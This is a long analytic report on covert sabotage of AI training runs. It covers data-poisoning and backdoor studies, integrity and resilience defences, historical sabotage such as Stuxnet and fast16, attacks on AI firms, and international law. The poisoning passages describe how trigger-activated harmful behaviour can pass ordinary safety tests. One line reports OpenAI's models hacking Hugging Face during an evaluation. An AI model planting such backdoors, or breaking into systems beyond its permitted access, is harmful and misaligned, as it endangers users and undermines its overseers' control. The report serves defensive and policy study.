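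Clean data can also make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, a study from November, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, the hidden behaviour was answering in German when a trigger was present. After training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the 8-billion-parameter model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar but clean examples, it did so 72 per cent of the time with the trigger and never without it.

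The proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave it ambiguous whether the behaviour belongs to the trigger or to the task, and that the clean examples remove the ambiguity.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The amount of clean data made little difference to Souly and colleagues' main results, but all of their models trained on large amounts of clean text, so they didn't test the poison alone. A frontier model's training data is also overwhelmingly clean, so the practical lesson from Clarke and colleagues is mostly about screening. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself may find nothing wrong, then mix it with ordinary data and get a backdoor.

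### Poisoning has not been shown to weaken a frontier model

Both studies measured a narrow behaviour that appears with a trigger, so neither shows that anyone could secretly make a frontier model worse overall. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if the model otherwise behaved normally, and in their fine-tuning experiments the poisoned models did about as well on standard tests as the unpoisoned ones. A state that wanted to hold back a rival's AI would instead need to make the model worse at most things without the cause being obvious.

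A general loss of ability is also harder to hide than a backdoor. Developers test a model repeatedly during training and have some idea of how well it should perform, which is how Hugging Face discovered its bug. That accident is better evidence than the poisoning studies that a hidden fault can lower a model's general performance, but the model was small and its developers noticed the problem. Developers might attribute a shortfall of a few per cent to bad luck. These experiments did not measure how large a shortfall a frontier developer would overlook.

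A backdoor could still delay a developer who found it. The developer would have to work out where it came from, whether there were others and which checkpoints to trust. This could take weeks even if the model's abilities were unaffected, and a false rumour of a backdoor might lead to some of the same work.

### What developers can do

Integrity checks look for errors and unwanted changes. Ma and colleagues found that silent errors were not reliably caught by a common method based on checksums, which are short values that reveal when data has changed. They recommended repeating some of the computation on a spare group of chips instead. Google now builds some of this checking into its hardware. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes a chip that can test itself and repeat calculations.

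Such checks take time. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, kept the training of two small models close to normal despite deliberately introduced faults, but this slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 per cent. On a 100-day run, that would add about two to seven days. A check that only prevented the 30-day delay in the example above would be worth having only if the chance of that delay was at least 6 to 23 per cent, depending on the slowdown. But it would also catch ordinary hardware faults, which are certain to occur in a large run.

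Repeating a calculation can't reveal a mistake in the data or the code, because the same wrong input gives the same wrong answer. Developers need a trusted record of what both should contain, and someone has to approve each change. That is a lot of work. In three months, ByteDance recorded 9,582 restarts caused by staff changing code or data, 17 per cent of all its training incidents. Its engineers treat human error as inevitable, and their system can quickly return to an earlier version of the code, which would also help after sabotage.

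ByteDance also stores backup checkpoints so that no single failure can destroy both a machine's data and the copy. This protects well against broken hardware. To guard against an intruder, a developer would also want some copies that nobody can alter from the training cluster, and would have to keep them for longer than an error is likely to go unnoticed. Checkpoints often run to terabytes, so keeping them all would be expensive, but keeping one a week would greatly reduce the worst losses.

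Repeatedly evaluating the model shortens the time before a hidden error is detected, which is usually the largest part of the delay the error causes. This works best when the error lowers the model's performance in general. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger that activates it. Clarke and colleagues' results also suggest that developers should test the model after it has learned from all the data together, and not rely on checks of each source.

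Spreading a run over several sites limits the damage from losing one. According to staff remarks in *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster because no single cluster had enough chips. One staff member said fault tolerance was the main need for the next tenfold increase in scale. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to make their runs harder to stop, whether or not they worry about sabotage.

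Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that divides the chips into groups that train separately and periodically share their progress, so that one group can fail without stopping the others. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, 40 per cent of capacity went to useful work when the chips formed a single group, compared with 86 per cent when they were divided into 16. The simulated failures were random, whereas an attacker could target several groups at once or the central system that combines their work. Extra sites also give little protection against a hidden error, which can spread between groups when they share results.

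### When a tampered model reaches users

If the developer never finds the tampering, it may cause no delay, and people will use a model that behaves in ways the developer doesn't know about.

Experiments have produced such models on a small scale. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 so that they obeyed harmful requests when a trigger was present. The Llama model still refused them without the trigger. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, a model gave misaligned answers, such as harmful or hostile ones, 15.7 per cent of the time when the trigger was present. With an ordinary prompt, it gave such answers about as rarely as it had before the training, so it would have passed a safety test that used only ordinary prompts.

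A prompt that only resembled the trigger could also set off the behaviour, producing misaligned answers about 10 per cent of the time, twice the rate of the untrained model. So even a saboteur who wanted a narrow fault could not be sure when it would appear. The models were small and the tests mostly harmless, but more capable systems do more important work. A hidden fault in a model that writes hospital software or helps to defend a power company's network could injure people who have nothing to do with the rivalry.

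Some of those people could be in the saboteur's own country, since leading models have users all over the world. For example, Cyber Command's operators might rely on a Chinese open model that the United States had secretly tampered with. Clarke and colleagues also warn that an unwanted trait could pass to a new model trained on the first one's outputs, so withdrawing the original might not remove the fault.

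This is a serious problem for anyone who favours covert sabotage to make AI development safer. Openly stopping a training run is unlikely to make the model more dangerous, because the developer knows about it and can restart from a sound checkpoint, but it may delay the developer by only a few days. Secretly altering a model might delay the developer by a month or more if the developer finds out. If the developer doesn't, the saboteur may have made a rival's AI less safe without slowing its development.

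## What past sabotage and attacks on AI companies show

States have secretly sabotaged rivals' technical projects before, mostly nuclear and missile programmes. These older cases can show how long a deliberately hidden fault escapes notice and how a government reacts when it finds one, which accidents in data centres can't. They are less useful for estimating how much time the victim lost, because experts still disagree about that. AI companies have so far suffered theft, break-ins and drone strikes, but there is no public record of a state sabotaging a training run.

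### Stuxnet and the argument over time lost

The United States and Israel made Stuxnet to damage centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. An early version was active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). It interfered with only six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one section of the plant, which could damage many machines without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

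Stuxnet also fed the control room at Natanz old readings from normal operation, so managers blamed human error (Aanonsen, 2025, *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*). The security researcher Ralph Langner estimated that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went on hiding the attack (quoted in Schneier, 2013, *More on Stuxnet*).

The deception lasted between two and three years. For the first couple of years, the Iranians knew only that their centrifuges were failing, the journalist David Sanger said in *Obama's 'Secret Wars' Against America's Threats* (2012). In summer 2010, a programming error let the code escape from Natanz and spread around the world. President Obama decided to speed up the attacks anyway, according to Sanger's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*.

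Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) produced the usual figure for Stuxnet's damage in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* They used international inspectors' counts to work out that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Iran's centrifuges broke often anyway, at rates of up to 10 per cent a year, so Stuxnet may have added roughly a year's worth of ordinary breakage. The evidence is indirect, and Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment Stuxnet was designed to attack, or rule out a badly made batch of centrifuges as the cause.

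Estimates of the delay vary much more. The Obama administration internally estimated it at 18 months to two years, according to a 2012 *New York Times* report quoted by the blog emptywheel. In February 2011 Albright's institute concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed "the continued buildup" of enriched uranium, according to Iran Times. The Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why* quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who thought Stuxnet had caused "only a temporary slow-down" at best. It adds that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

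*Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) goes furthest, arguing that Iran may have gained from Stuxnet. The attack exposed weaknesses at Natanz that Iran might otherwise have missed, and production rose the following year, according to Datamation's *Stuxnet may have strengthened Iran's nuclear capabilities*. Meanwhile, the rest of the world believed the programme had stalled.

Some of these estimates are compatible, because a plant's uranium stock can keep growing even when it adds machines more slowly. The official estimate deserves caution because it came from the government that ran the operation. But rising production doesn't prove that Iran gained from Stuxnet, because nobody knows how much Natanz would have produced without it. A delay of some months in the plant's expansion is well supported, but a two-year delay and a net gain for Iran are much more speculative.

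Estimates of how long bombing delayed Iran's nuclear program also differed. After American aircraft struck three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, early US intelligence put the delay at a few months, as Fortune (2025) reported. The following week the Pentagon put it at close to two years, according to Al-Monitor's *Pentagon* (2025). So secrecy is not the only reason for the uncertainty about Stuxnet. Estimating a delay means guessing how quickly the victim will recover and how fast it would otherwise have moved.

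The scholar Rebecca Slayton estimated that Stuxnet cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions, according to a summary by ISSF, a review forum for security scholars. But both sides seemed to value the fate of Iran's programme at around $10 billion a year, so the cost was unlikely to deter either of them.

Iran repaired the plant, but its engineers began to suspect sabotage whenever equipment failed, which slowed them further. Iran also made offensive cyber operations a priority, and in 2012 it used malware that erased data, according to Aanonsen. The attackers also had to strike repeatedly. Zetter reported in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that a fire in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, and that an explosion and blackout followed in April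 2021.

When centrifuges failed at Natanz, Iran kept the uranium it had already enriched, but a developer who finds a hidden error in a training run may have to discard all the training done since the last checkpoint before the error. A shorter deception could therefore do proportionately more harm to a training run than to uranium enrichment.

### fast16, the closest precedent

The closest known precedent for spoiling a computation became public in April 2026. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes code from 2005 that altered the results of high-precision engineering software. The code was designed to introduce small, systematic errors, not to steal files or break machines. It also spread to other computers in the same facility, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on a colleague's machine would probably have got the same wrong answer. A check on a separate, clean system would have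 exposed the problem.

Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) concluded in May that the code was probably meant to corrupt simulations of nuclear weapons. The code interfered only with simulations of high explosives. Its final changes took effect when the simulated material was as dense as uranium inside a detonating nuclear weapon, and they made the software report too little pressure. The attackers tailored the code to as many as ten versions of the simulation software, which suggests that they followed their target's updates for years.

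Iran was the likely target of fast16, given the malware's date, its focus on uranium and Iran's known use of the targeted software. However, the physicist David Albright told Zetter that North Korea or Syria could not be excluded (*Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*). The United States or an ally probably made the code. A leaked NSA tool listed fast16 with a note to operators, "nothing to see here". SentinelOne described fast16 as at least five years older than Stuxnet, but Zetter points out that preparations for Stuxnet were under way in 2005, so the two may have been parts of one campaign.

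It is unclear what fast16 achieved. Symantec thought it would probably have delayed a weapon, but could not measure the delay. Albright expected it to waste time and damage morale as engineers tried to fix a design that might have been sound. One hint that the engineers blamed the software is that the attackers added support for an older version after a newer one, perhaps because the engineers had gone back to the older one in search of better results.

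Even technically brilliant sabotage may have achieved very little, because Iran may not have had much of a weapons programme to delay. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, two years before the date of the code. Israeli and German intelligence believed the work resumed in 2005, and Albright thinks it continued on a small scale through simulations.

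Nobody publicly explained fast16 for more than 20 years. Its name appeared in the 2017 leak of NSA tools, and someone uploaded a copy to a public malware database that October. A SentinelOne researcher found the copy in 2019, but could not work out what it did until he and a colleague used AI to analyse it. It is not publicly known whether the victims ever found it. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, treats the disclosure with suspicion, as a display of American power.

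fast16 was designed to make every machine produce the same wrong answer. This is worrying for AI because Google's method of repeating a training step and comparing chips would miss an error that all the chips shared. But an AI developer's routine tests would probably reveal a broad loss of ability, whereas weapons designers who rely on simulations can't easily check them against a real explosion. The case is good evidence that a state could build such a tool, but much weaker evidence that the tool would stay hidden in a modern laboratory.

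### North Korea's failed missile tests

In March 2017 Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* that Obama had ordered the Pentagon in 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. Seven of eight launches of the Musudan, a medium-range missile, failed in 2016, but sabotage may not have caused any of the failures.

Sceptics such as the missile analyst Jeffrey Lewis replied that new missiles often fail, and that other North Korean missiles flew well in the same period. Sabotage aimed only at the Musudan could explain the difference, but so could a bad design and rushed testing. In July 2017 North Korea flew its first intercontinental missile, which used a different engine. Any delay to the whole programme was therefore short, though sabotage may have badly set back the Musudan.

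The North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un, reportedly ordered an investigation into whether the United States was sabotaging the launches. If he did, the programme lost some time to suspicion, whether or not an attack had taken place.

| Case | Target | Effect | Time to discovery | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Centrifuges at Natanz, Iran | About 1,000 replaced | Two to three years | Disputed, from almost none to two years | Repairs, distrust of equipment, more offensive cyber work |
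| fast16 | Nuclear weapon simulations, probably Iranian | False results | Unknown for the victims; over 20 years for the public | Not measured | Unknown |
| North Korean missile tests | Mainly the Musudan, if sabotage occurred | Failed launches of disputed cause | About three years until press reports | Unknown | A reported investigation and a new engine |

### Intrusions into AI companies

Most known intrusions into AI companies were thefts, and many of the culprits were not states. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and copied details from staff discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI told its employees in April but did not tell the public, and the *New York Times* revealed the breach more than a year later. OpenAI's executives thought the hacker was a private individual and that no customer data had been lost.

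Some thieves are insiders. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and computing systems for the benefit of China. Suppliers are another weak point. Mercor, a start-up that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed a major data breach in April 2026, as Fortune reported.

In July 2026 the start-up Hacktron breached OpenAI, which shows that an attacker did not need a government's resources to get into a leading AI company. That month OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked into Hugging Face during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

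In one case, an intern did sabotage model training. ByteDance said in October 2024 that it had dismissed the intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's training work. Posts online claimed that the interference had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those claims exaggerated and said its commercial models were unaffected. It later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. That figure is a better guide to the damage than the online claims, although ByteDance had reasons to play down the incident.

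The ByteDance case shows that someone with legitimate access can deliberately interfere with training. A foreign intelligence service would have to obtain that access, perhaps by recruiting an employee.

### Distillation is not sabotage

American complaints about Chinese AI companies mostly concern copying. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, meaning they trained their own models on American models' answers, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

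An American developer whose model is distilled may lose customers and part of its lead, and may have grounds to complain that someone broke its terms of use. But its model still works, its data is unchanged and its next training run continues on schedule. Calling distillation sabotage would make a retaliatory attack on a Chinese training run look like a response in kind when it would be a serious escalation.

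Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped China narrow the gap. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one American official considered it the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. Either way, distillation makes sabotage less attractive, because a developer that lost a training run could recover some of the lost ground by learning from a competitor's released model.

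### Drone strikes on Gulf data centres

Iran openly attacked cloud data centres during its war with the United States and Israel. On 1 March 2026, drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone had landed near the third, in Bahrain (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026).

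Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain damaged buildings and cut power. They disrupted about 60 cloud services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The disruption affected banking and payments, Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Some services were still not working normally ten days later, according to the unsigned *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

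Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into separate zones so that a failure in one leaves the others running. The Iranian drone attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Recovery estimates based on accidents leave out simultaneous losses like these.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it handled work for the American military. The US military runs the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but it did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. None of these reports mentions damage to a training run. The strikes are evidence that a state at war will attack the buildings AI depends on, and that such attacks also affect banks and their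 customers, but they are not evidence of a campaign to slow AI development.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, proposes five levels for judging how well a developer protects its weights. It defines each level by the strongest attacker that the developer could probably stop in most cases. It also gives rough upper limits for what each attacker could spend on one operation.

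| Level | Attacker the developer should usually stop | Rough limit on the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 and several weeks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million, ten people and several months |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber agencies | $10 million, 100 people and a year |
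| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion, 1,000 people and several years |

In 2024, RAND considered level 5 out of reach and thought developers would need help from national security agencies to achieve it. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in Situational Awareness from that June, criticized laboratories for still comparing their security with that of "random tech startups". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judged frontier research vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by China.

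Laboratories have improved their security since then, but it is hard to tell by how much. When Anthropic introduced stricter security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most non-state attackers, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company. That corresponds to about level 3 at best. A reasonable guess is that leading laboratories are now around level 3, with better protection for their most valuable systems. Careful laboratories keep secret the details needed to confirm this.

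AI has also made the budgets RAND assigned to each class of attacker look dated. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, well within the budget of RAND's amateur attacker. With the model's safeguards on, an amateur could not simply repeat that result against a monitored laboratory, but developers should expect each class of attacker to be able to do more than RAND assumed.

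The scale is about theft, so a laboratory could do well on it and still be exposed to sabotage. Limits on outgoing data help a great deal against theft, because a thief has to copy a very large file out of the building, but they do little to stop a saboteur, who only has to change something inside.

### Why successful sabotage might leave no record

The absence of a documented case is evidence against open attacks. If a state had destroyed a major training cluster, satellite images, customers or staff would probably have revealed it. The absence is much weaker evidence against hidden sabotage, because developers could easily mistake the resulting faults for accidents, as Iran did with Stuxnet.

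A developer that found sabotage might keep quiet, because an announcement could alarm investors and customers and would reveal to the attacker which method had failed. Companies may keep quiet even about lesser incidents, as OpenAI did about the 2023 break-in. The victim's government might also prefer secrecy while it investigated or planned a response.

Attackers have even less reason to disclose their operations. A programming error exposed Stuxnet, a leak of NSA tools pointed researchers to fast16, and journalists revealed the alleged campaign against North Korea. Neither the attacker nor the victim was the first to announce any of these operations. There may be others that were never exposed, probably including some of the best concealed.

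Past attacks don't justify assuming that states are already sabotaging AI training. Leading American and Chinese developers have kept releasing better models, so any hidden campaign has not stopped them, although it could have slowed them by an amount outsiders can't measure. A developer that treated every unexplained error as a foreign attack would waste weeks looking for intruders when the cause was a bad chip, much as Iran's engineers did after they learned about Stuxnet.

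## What international law says about disabling a rival's training run

No treaty deals specifically with sabotaging another country's AI development, so lawyers apply older, more general rules. Principles such as sovereignty and non-intervention already apply to states that develop military AI, according to HCSS (2025), a Dutch research centre. How far they protect a training run depends on what the intruder does and on a dispute about sovereignty. Under some governments' views, a state could secretly spoil a rival's run without breaking international law.

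### Force, intervention and sovereignty

The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. A cyber operation is usually considered a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical attack that would count as one. This test comes from the Tallinn Manual, a study by international legal experts hosted by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. The manual is not binding, but it has strongly influenced Western governments.

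The rule of non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as economic policy. *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* points out that most cyber operations fall short of force and don't fit this rule well either. Their legality therefore depends largely on whether sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break.

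Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts governments' published positions into three camps:

- France and the African Union, which has 55 members, hold that any unauthorised access by a state to computers on another's territory is a violation.
- The Tallinn Manual and most Western states, as well as Japan, require physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with government functions such as elections.
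- Britain does not accept that international law yet contains a separate rule of sovereignty for cyberspace, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

Britain and the United States have an obvious reason for their positions, since a strict rule would make much of their own spying unlawful. Kurosaki argues that these positions now leave the two countries' AI developers without clear legal protection. Kurosaki also argues that customary law, the practices states follow because they consider them legally required, is moving towards the strict view. The number of governments that now state this view supports the second claim.

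One objection is that states, including those that champion sovereignty, keep breaking into each other's networks. Kurosaki replies that a state that breaks a rule and denies doing so leaves the rule intact. This reply fits China and Russia, which deny their intrusions, but it is weaker when even the victim barely objects. For example, after hackers took the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, a former director of the CIA and NSA called the theft "honorable espionage work".

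### Four operations against a training run

The table applies the three rules to four operations. "Strict view" means the French and African Union position. Under Britain's view, every entry in the last column would be "no".

| Operation | Use of force | Unlawful intervention | Breach of sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | No | Very unlikely | Only on the strict view |
| Corrupting a run without physical damage | Very unlikely | Disputed, depends on the aim | Yes on the strict view, disputed under the Tallinn Manual |
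| Shutting down a data centre | Disputed | Possible | Yes on the strict view, and under the manual if equipment needs repair |
| Damaging its equipment | Probably, unless the damage is slight | Possible | Yes |

Copying a model's weights leaves the victim's model working and doesn't force its government to do anything, so only the strict view makes the theft unlawful. Yet the Biden administration considered weights important enough to put export controls on the most advanced ones. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

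Corrupting a run is much harder to classify. In a chapter summarised in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024), Gary Corn, formerly Cyber Command's top lawyer, and Eric Talbot Jensen considered whether the United States could lawfully poison China's training data. They did not advocate it, but concluded that carefully designed sabotage might not cross any legal threshold. They argued that it could become unlawful intervention if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected right.

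Kurosaki doubts that secret poisoning would count as intervention under Britain's approach, because the victim's government remains free to choose its policies. That is convincing for a single hidden backdoor, but a sustained campaign to keep a country from ever building a frontier model would take away a choice about technology that the government is entitled to make. A public demand to stop training, backed by sabotage, would be even more clearly coercive, so a state that sabotages in secret is on somewhat safer legal ground than one that announces its demands.

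Corn and Jensen's conclusion also depends on which view of sovereignty is right. On the strict view, the United States would break the law as soon as it entered the Chinese network. Under the Tallinn Manual, legality would depend partly on whether a corrupted run counts as a loss of functionality, since the chips still work at full speed but produce a bad model. Kurosaki notes that nobody could demonstrate the impairment until its effects appeared, perhaps years later.

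The closest worked example to shutting down a training run is *Scenario 03* from CCDCOE, the centre that hosted the Tallinn process. It describes a cyber operation against a power company that causes inconvenience and economic loss but no injury or physical damage, and leaves open whether this is a use of force. France has said it does not rule out classing a cyber operation as a use of force even if it has no physical effects. The case for calling a shutdown a use of force would be weaker for a data centre that only trains models than for a power grid, but might be stronger if the data centre also runs hospital systems.

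The Tallinn Manual's experts agreed that a system loses functionality when someone has to repair or replace physical parts. They disagreed about lesser disruption, such as having to reinstall software. An attack that visibly stops a training run could therefore fall below the manual's threshold if engineers fix the problem within days.

Damage to equipment comes closest to a conventional attack, but even here states have given little guidance. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force, yet Corn and Jensen found that no state had said so. A victim may want to avoid the label because it creates pressure to retaliate.

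The location of the chips also matters, because sovereignty is tied to territory. If an American developer rented a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and a rival damaged it, the Emirates would have the clearest claim that their sovereignty had been breached. The United States might have a weaker legal case even if it suffered the greater strategic loss.

### What the victim may do in return

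A victim state can always take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats. Countermeasures, by contrast, are acts that would normally be unlawful but become lawful because they respond to another state's breach. For example, if another government shut down its data centre, a state could temporarily block that government's servers.

A victim state may take countermeasures only to end the breach or obtain reparation, not to punish, and must normally ask the other state to comply first, except in urgent cases. Countermeasures must be proportionate and reversible as far as possible, and they must not involve force. They must also target the responsible state. Weak attribution is therefore a legal risk as well as a practical one, because a government that acts against the wrong country commits a breach of its own.

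A state can take countermeasures only in response to a prior breach, which creates a practical problem for the British and American positions. Kurosaki argues that if a rival copied the weights behind an American defence system, the United States would have no clear basis for calling the intrusion unlawful. It could still impose sanctions or indict the hackers, as it has for a decade, but its allies would lack a shared legal ground for anything stronger. A state can also plead necessity, but only in the face of a grave and imminent danger, which a hidden fault in a model would rarely establish.

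Corn and Jensen think that in most cases a state could not justify sabotage as a countermeasure against a rival's AI programme, because ordinary research and development breaks no rule. The case for a countermeasure would be stronger if the rival were training on data or weights that it had obtained through a breach. Even then, secretly corrupting the new model would be hard to reverse, and the rival would not have received a demand it could comply with.

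A state may lawfully respond with force only if it has suffered an armed attack. The International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force, whereas the United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. If a cyber operation destroyed a few hundred chips and hurt nobody, the United States might therefore claim a right to strike back that most other governments would reject.

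### Self-defence against a model not yet built

Some strategists fear that a rival's future model could give the rival a decisive military advantage. A government that shared this fear might want to call an early attack self-defence. The UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many states also accept a right to act against an imminent attack. Under the classic formula, which comes from a nineteenth-century dispute between the United States and Britain, the necessity must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means".

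The Tallinn Manual is somewhat more permissive. Most of its experts thought a state could act in its last window of opportunity to defend itself, even if the attack would not come for some time. This supports the argument for acting during training, because a finished model might be much harder to stop than an unfinished one. But the experts also required that the opponent had committed itself to an attack. A company training a general-purpose model has made no such commitment and, as far as anyone can tell, neither has its government. The model might never have a military use, or the run might fail.

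Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI would count as an imminent armed attack. Precedent is also unfavourable to a self-defence claim. Israel made one when it bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. A reactor that might lead to a bomb was a more specific danger than a training run is.

A few scholars would relax the test. *Embodied artificial intelligence and jus ad bellum necessity* proposes letting a state act against a hidden threat of grave force that is not yet imminent, which it concedes is "undeniably controversial". The main problem with such a rule is that any state could use it. If it allowed the United States to attack a Chinese data centre out of fear of a Chinese model, it would also allow China to attack an American data centre for the same reason.

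### When a data centre becomes a lawful target in war

Once an armed conflict has begun, a different body of law governs what each side may attack. An object is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if attacking it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Both tests come from a 1977 treaty, and states outside it, including the United States, accept their core as customary law.

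A commercial data centre can meet the first test if it runs military software, even if most of its customers are civilians. Iran used similar reasoning to justify its attack on the Amazon site in Bahrain. If the site did handle American military work, it may have met the first test. Whether it met the second is less certain, because a cloud provider can move work elsewhere, and an attacker gains little by destroying a building if the military's software is running in another country minutes later.

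The legal case for attacking a training run is weaker than the case for attacking a data centre that already serves the military. The developer would have to be building the model for military use, and the possibility that an army might buy it some day is not enough. Disabling the run would also have to offer a definite military advantage, which it would not if the model were due in eight months and both sides expected the war to end in three. The United States defines military targets more broadly than most states do, and includes objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight. A government could try to stretch that definition to cover a leading AI company, whose products support much of the economy.

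Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target must not cause civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also counts foreseeable indirect harm, such as the deaths of patients whose hospital has lost its records. Inconvenience and ordinary financial loss generally don't count, so the rule gives little protection to customers who can't pay by card for a week.

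Attackers must also take feasible precautions. If a cyber operation could disable the military's part of a data centre without disabling the rest, they would have to consider using one before bombing the building.

Lawyers disagree about whether these protections cover purely digital harm. In a 2019 position paper, the ICRC argued that disabling a computer network in wartime is an attack, whether by physical or digital means, so the rules on targeting apply. Most of the Tallinn Manual experts thought that data is not an "object", which would give a civilian developer's training data or checkpoints much less protection than its chips. This is an odd result, because the data may be worth as much as the building. The ICRC has warned about this gap in protection for essential civilian data.

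### The UN norms and the 2015 pledge

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for peacetime, and the General Assembly called on all members to follow them. One is that states should not knowingly damage critical infrastructure, or impair its service to the public, in ways that violate international law. That condition weakens the norm considerably, because it makes the norm subject to the same disputes about what the law forbids.

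Each state decides which infrastructure is critical, so Britain's classification of data centres as critical helps its case that an attack on one would violate the norm. According to Kurosaki, a US executive order in June 2026 told federal agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of AI systems as critical national infrastructure. Neither step clearly protects a training run, which provides no service to the public until the model is finished. Under another norm, states should prevent "harmful hidden functions" in technology products, a description that would fit a backdoor in a widely used model well.

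The Global Mechanism, the UN's permanent forum for this work, began in 2026. The United States opposed giving it a dedicated group on international law, so the forum may be slow to settle the dispute over sovereignty. The UN also held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, 2026), but the Dialogue's mandate excludes military matters.

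In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. That pledge would prohibit stealing an AI company's weights for a competitor, but it did not cover sabotage or theft for an intelligence service. American officials later accused China of violating the pledge.

### The US-China talks on AI

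Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 meeting in Beijing to begin official talks on AI. The two governments had not held any since May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations.

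Xi's visit to Washington later that month produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and an agreement to create a channel for reporting AI incidents (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026). The two countries' militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

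On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China would share methods for testing models and alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan contained no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, officials had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

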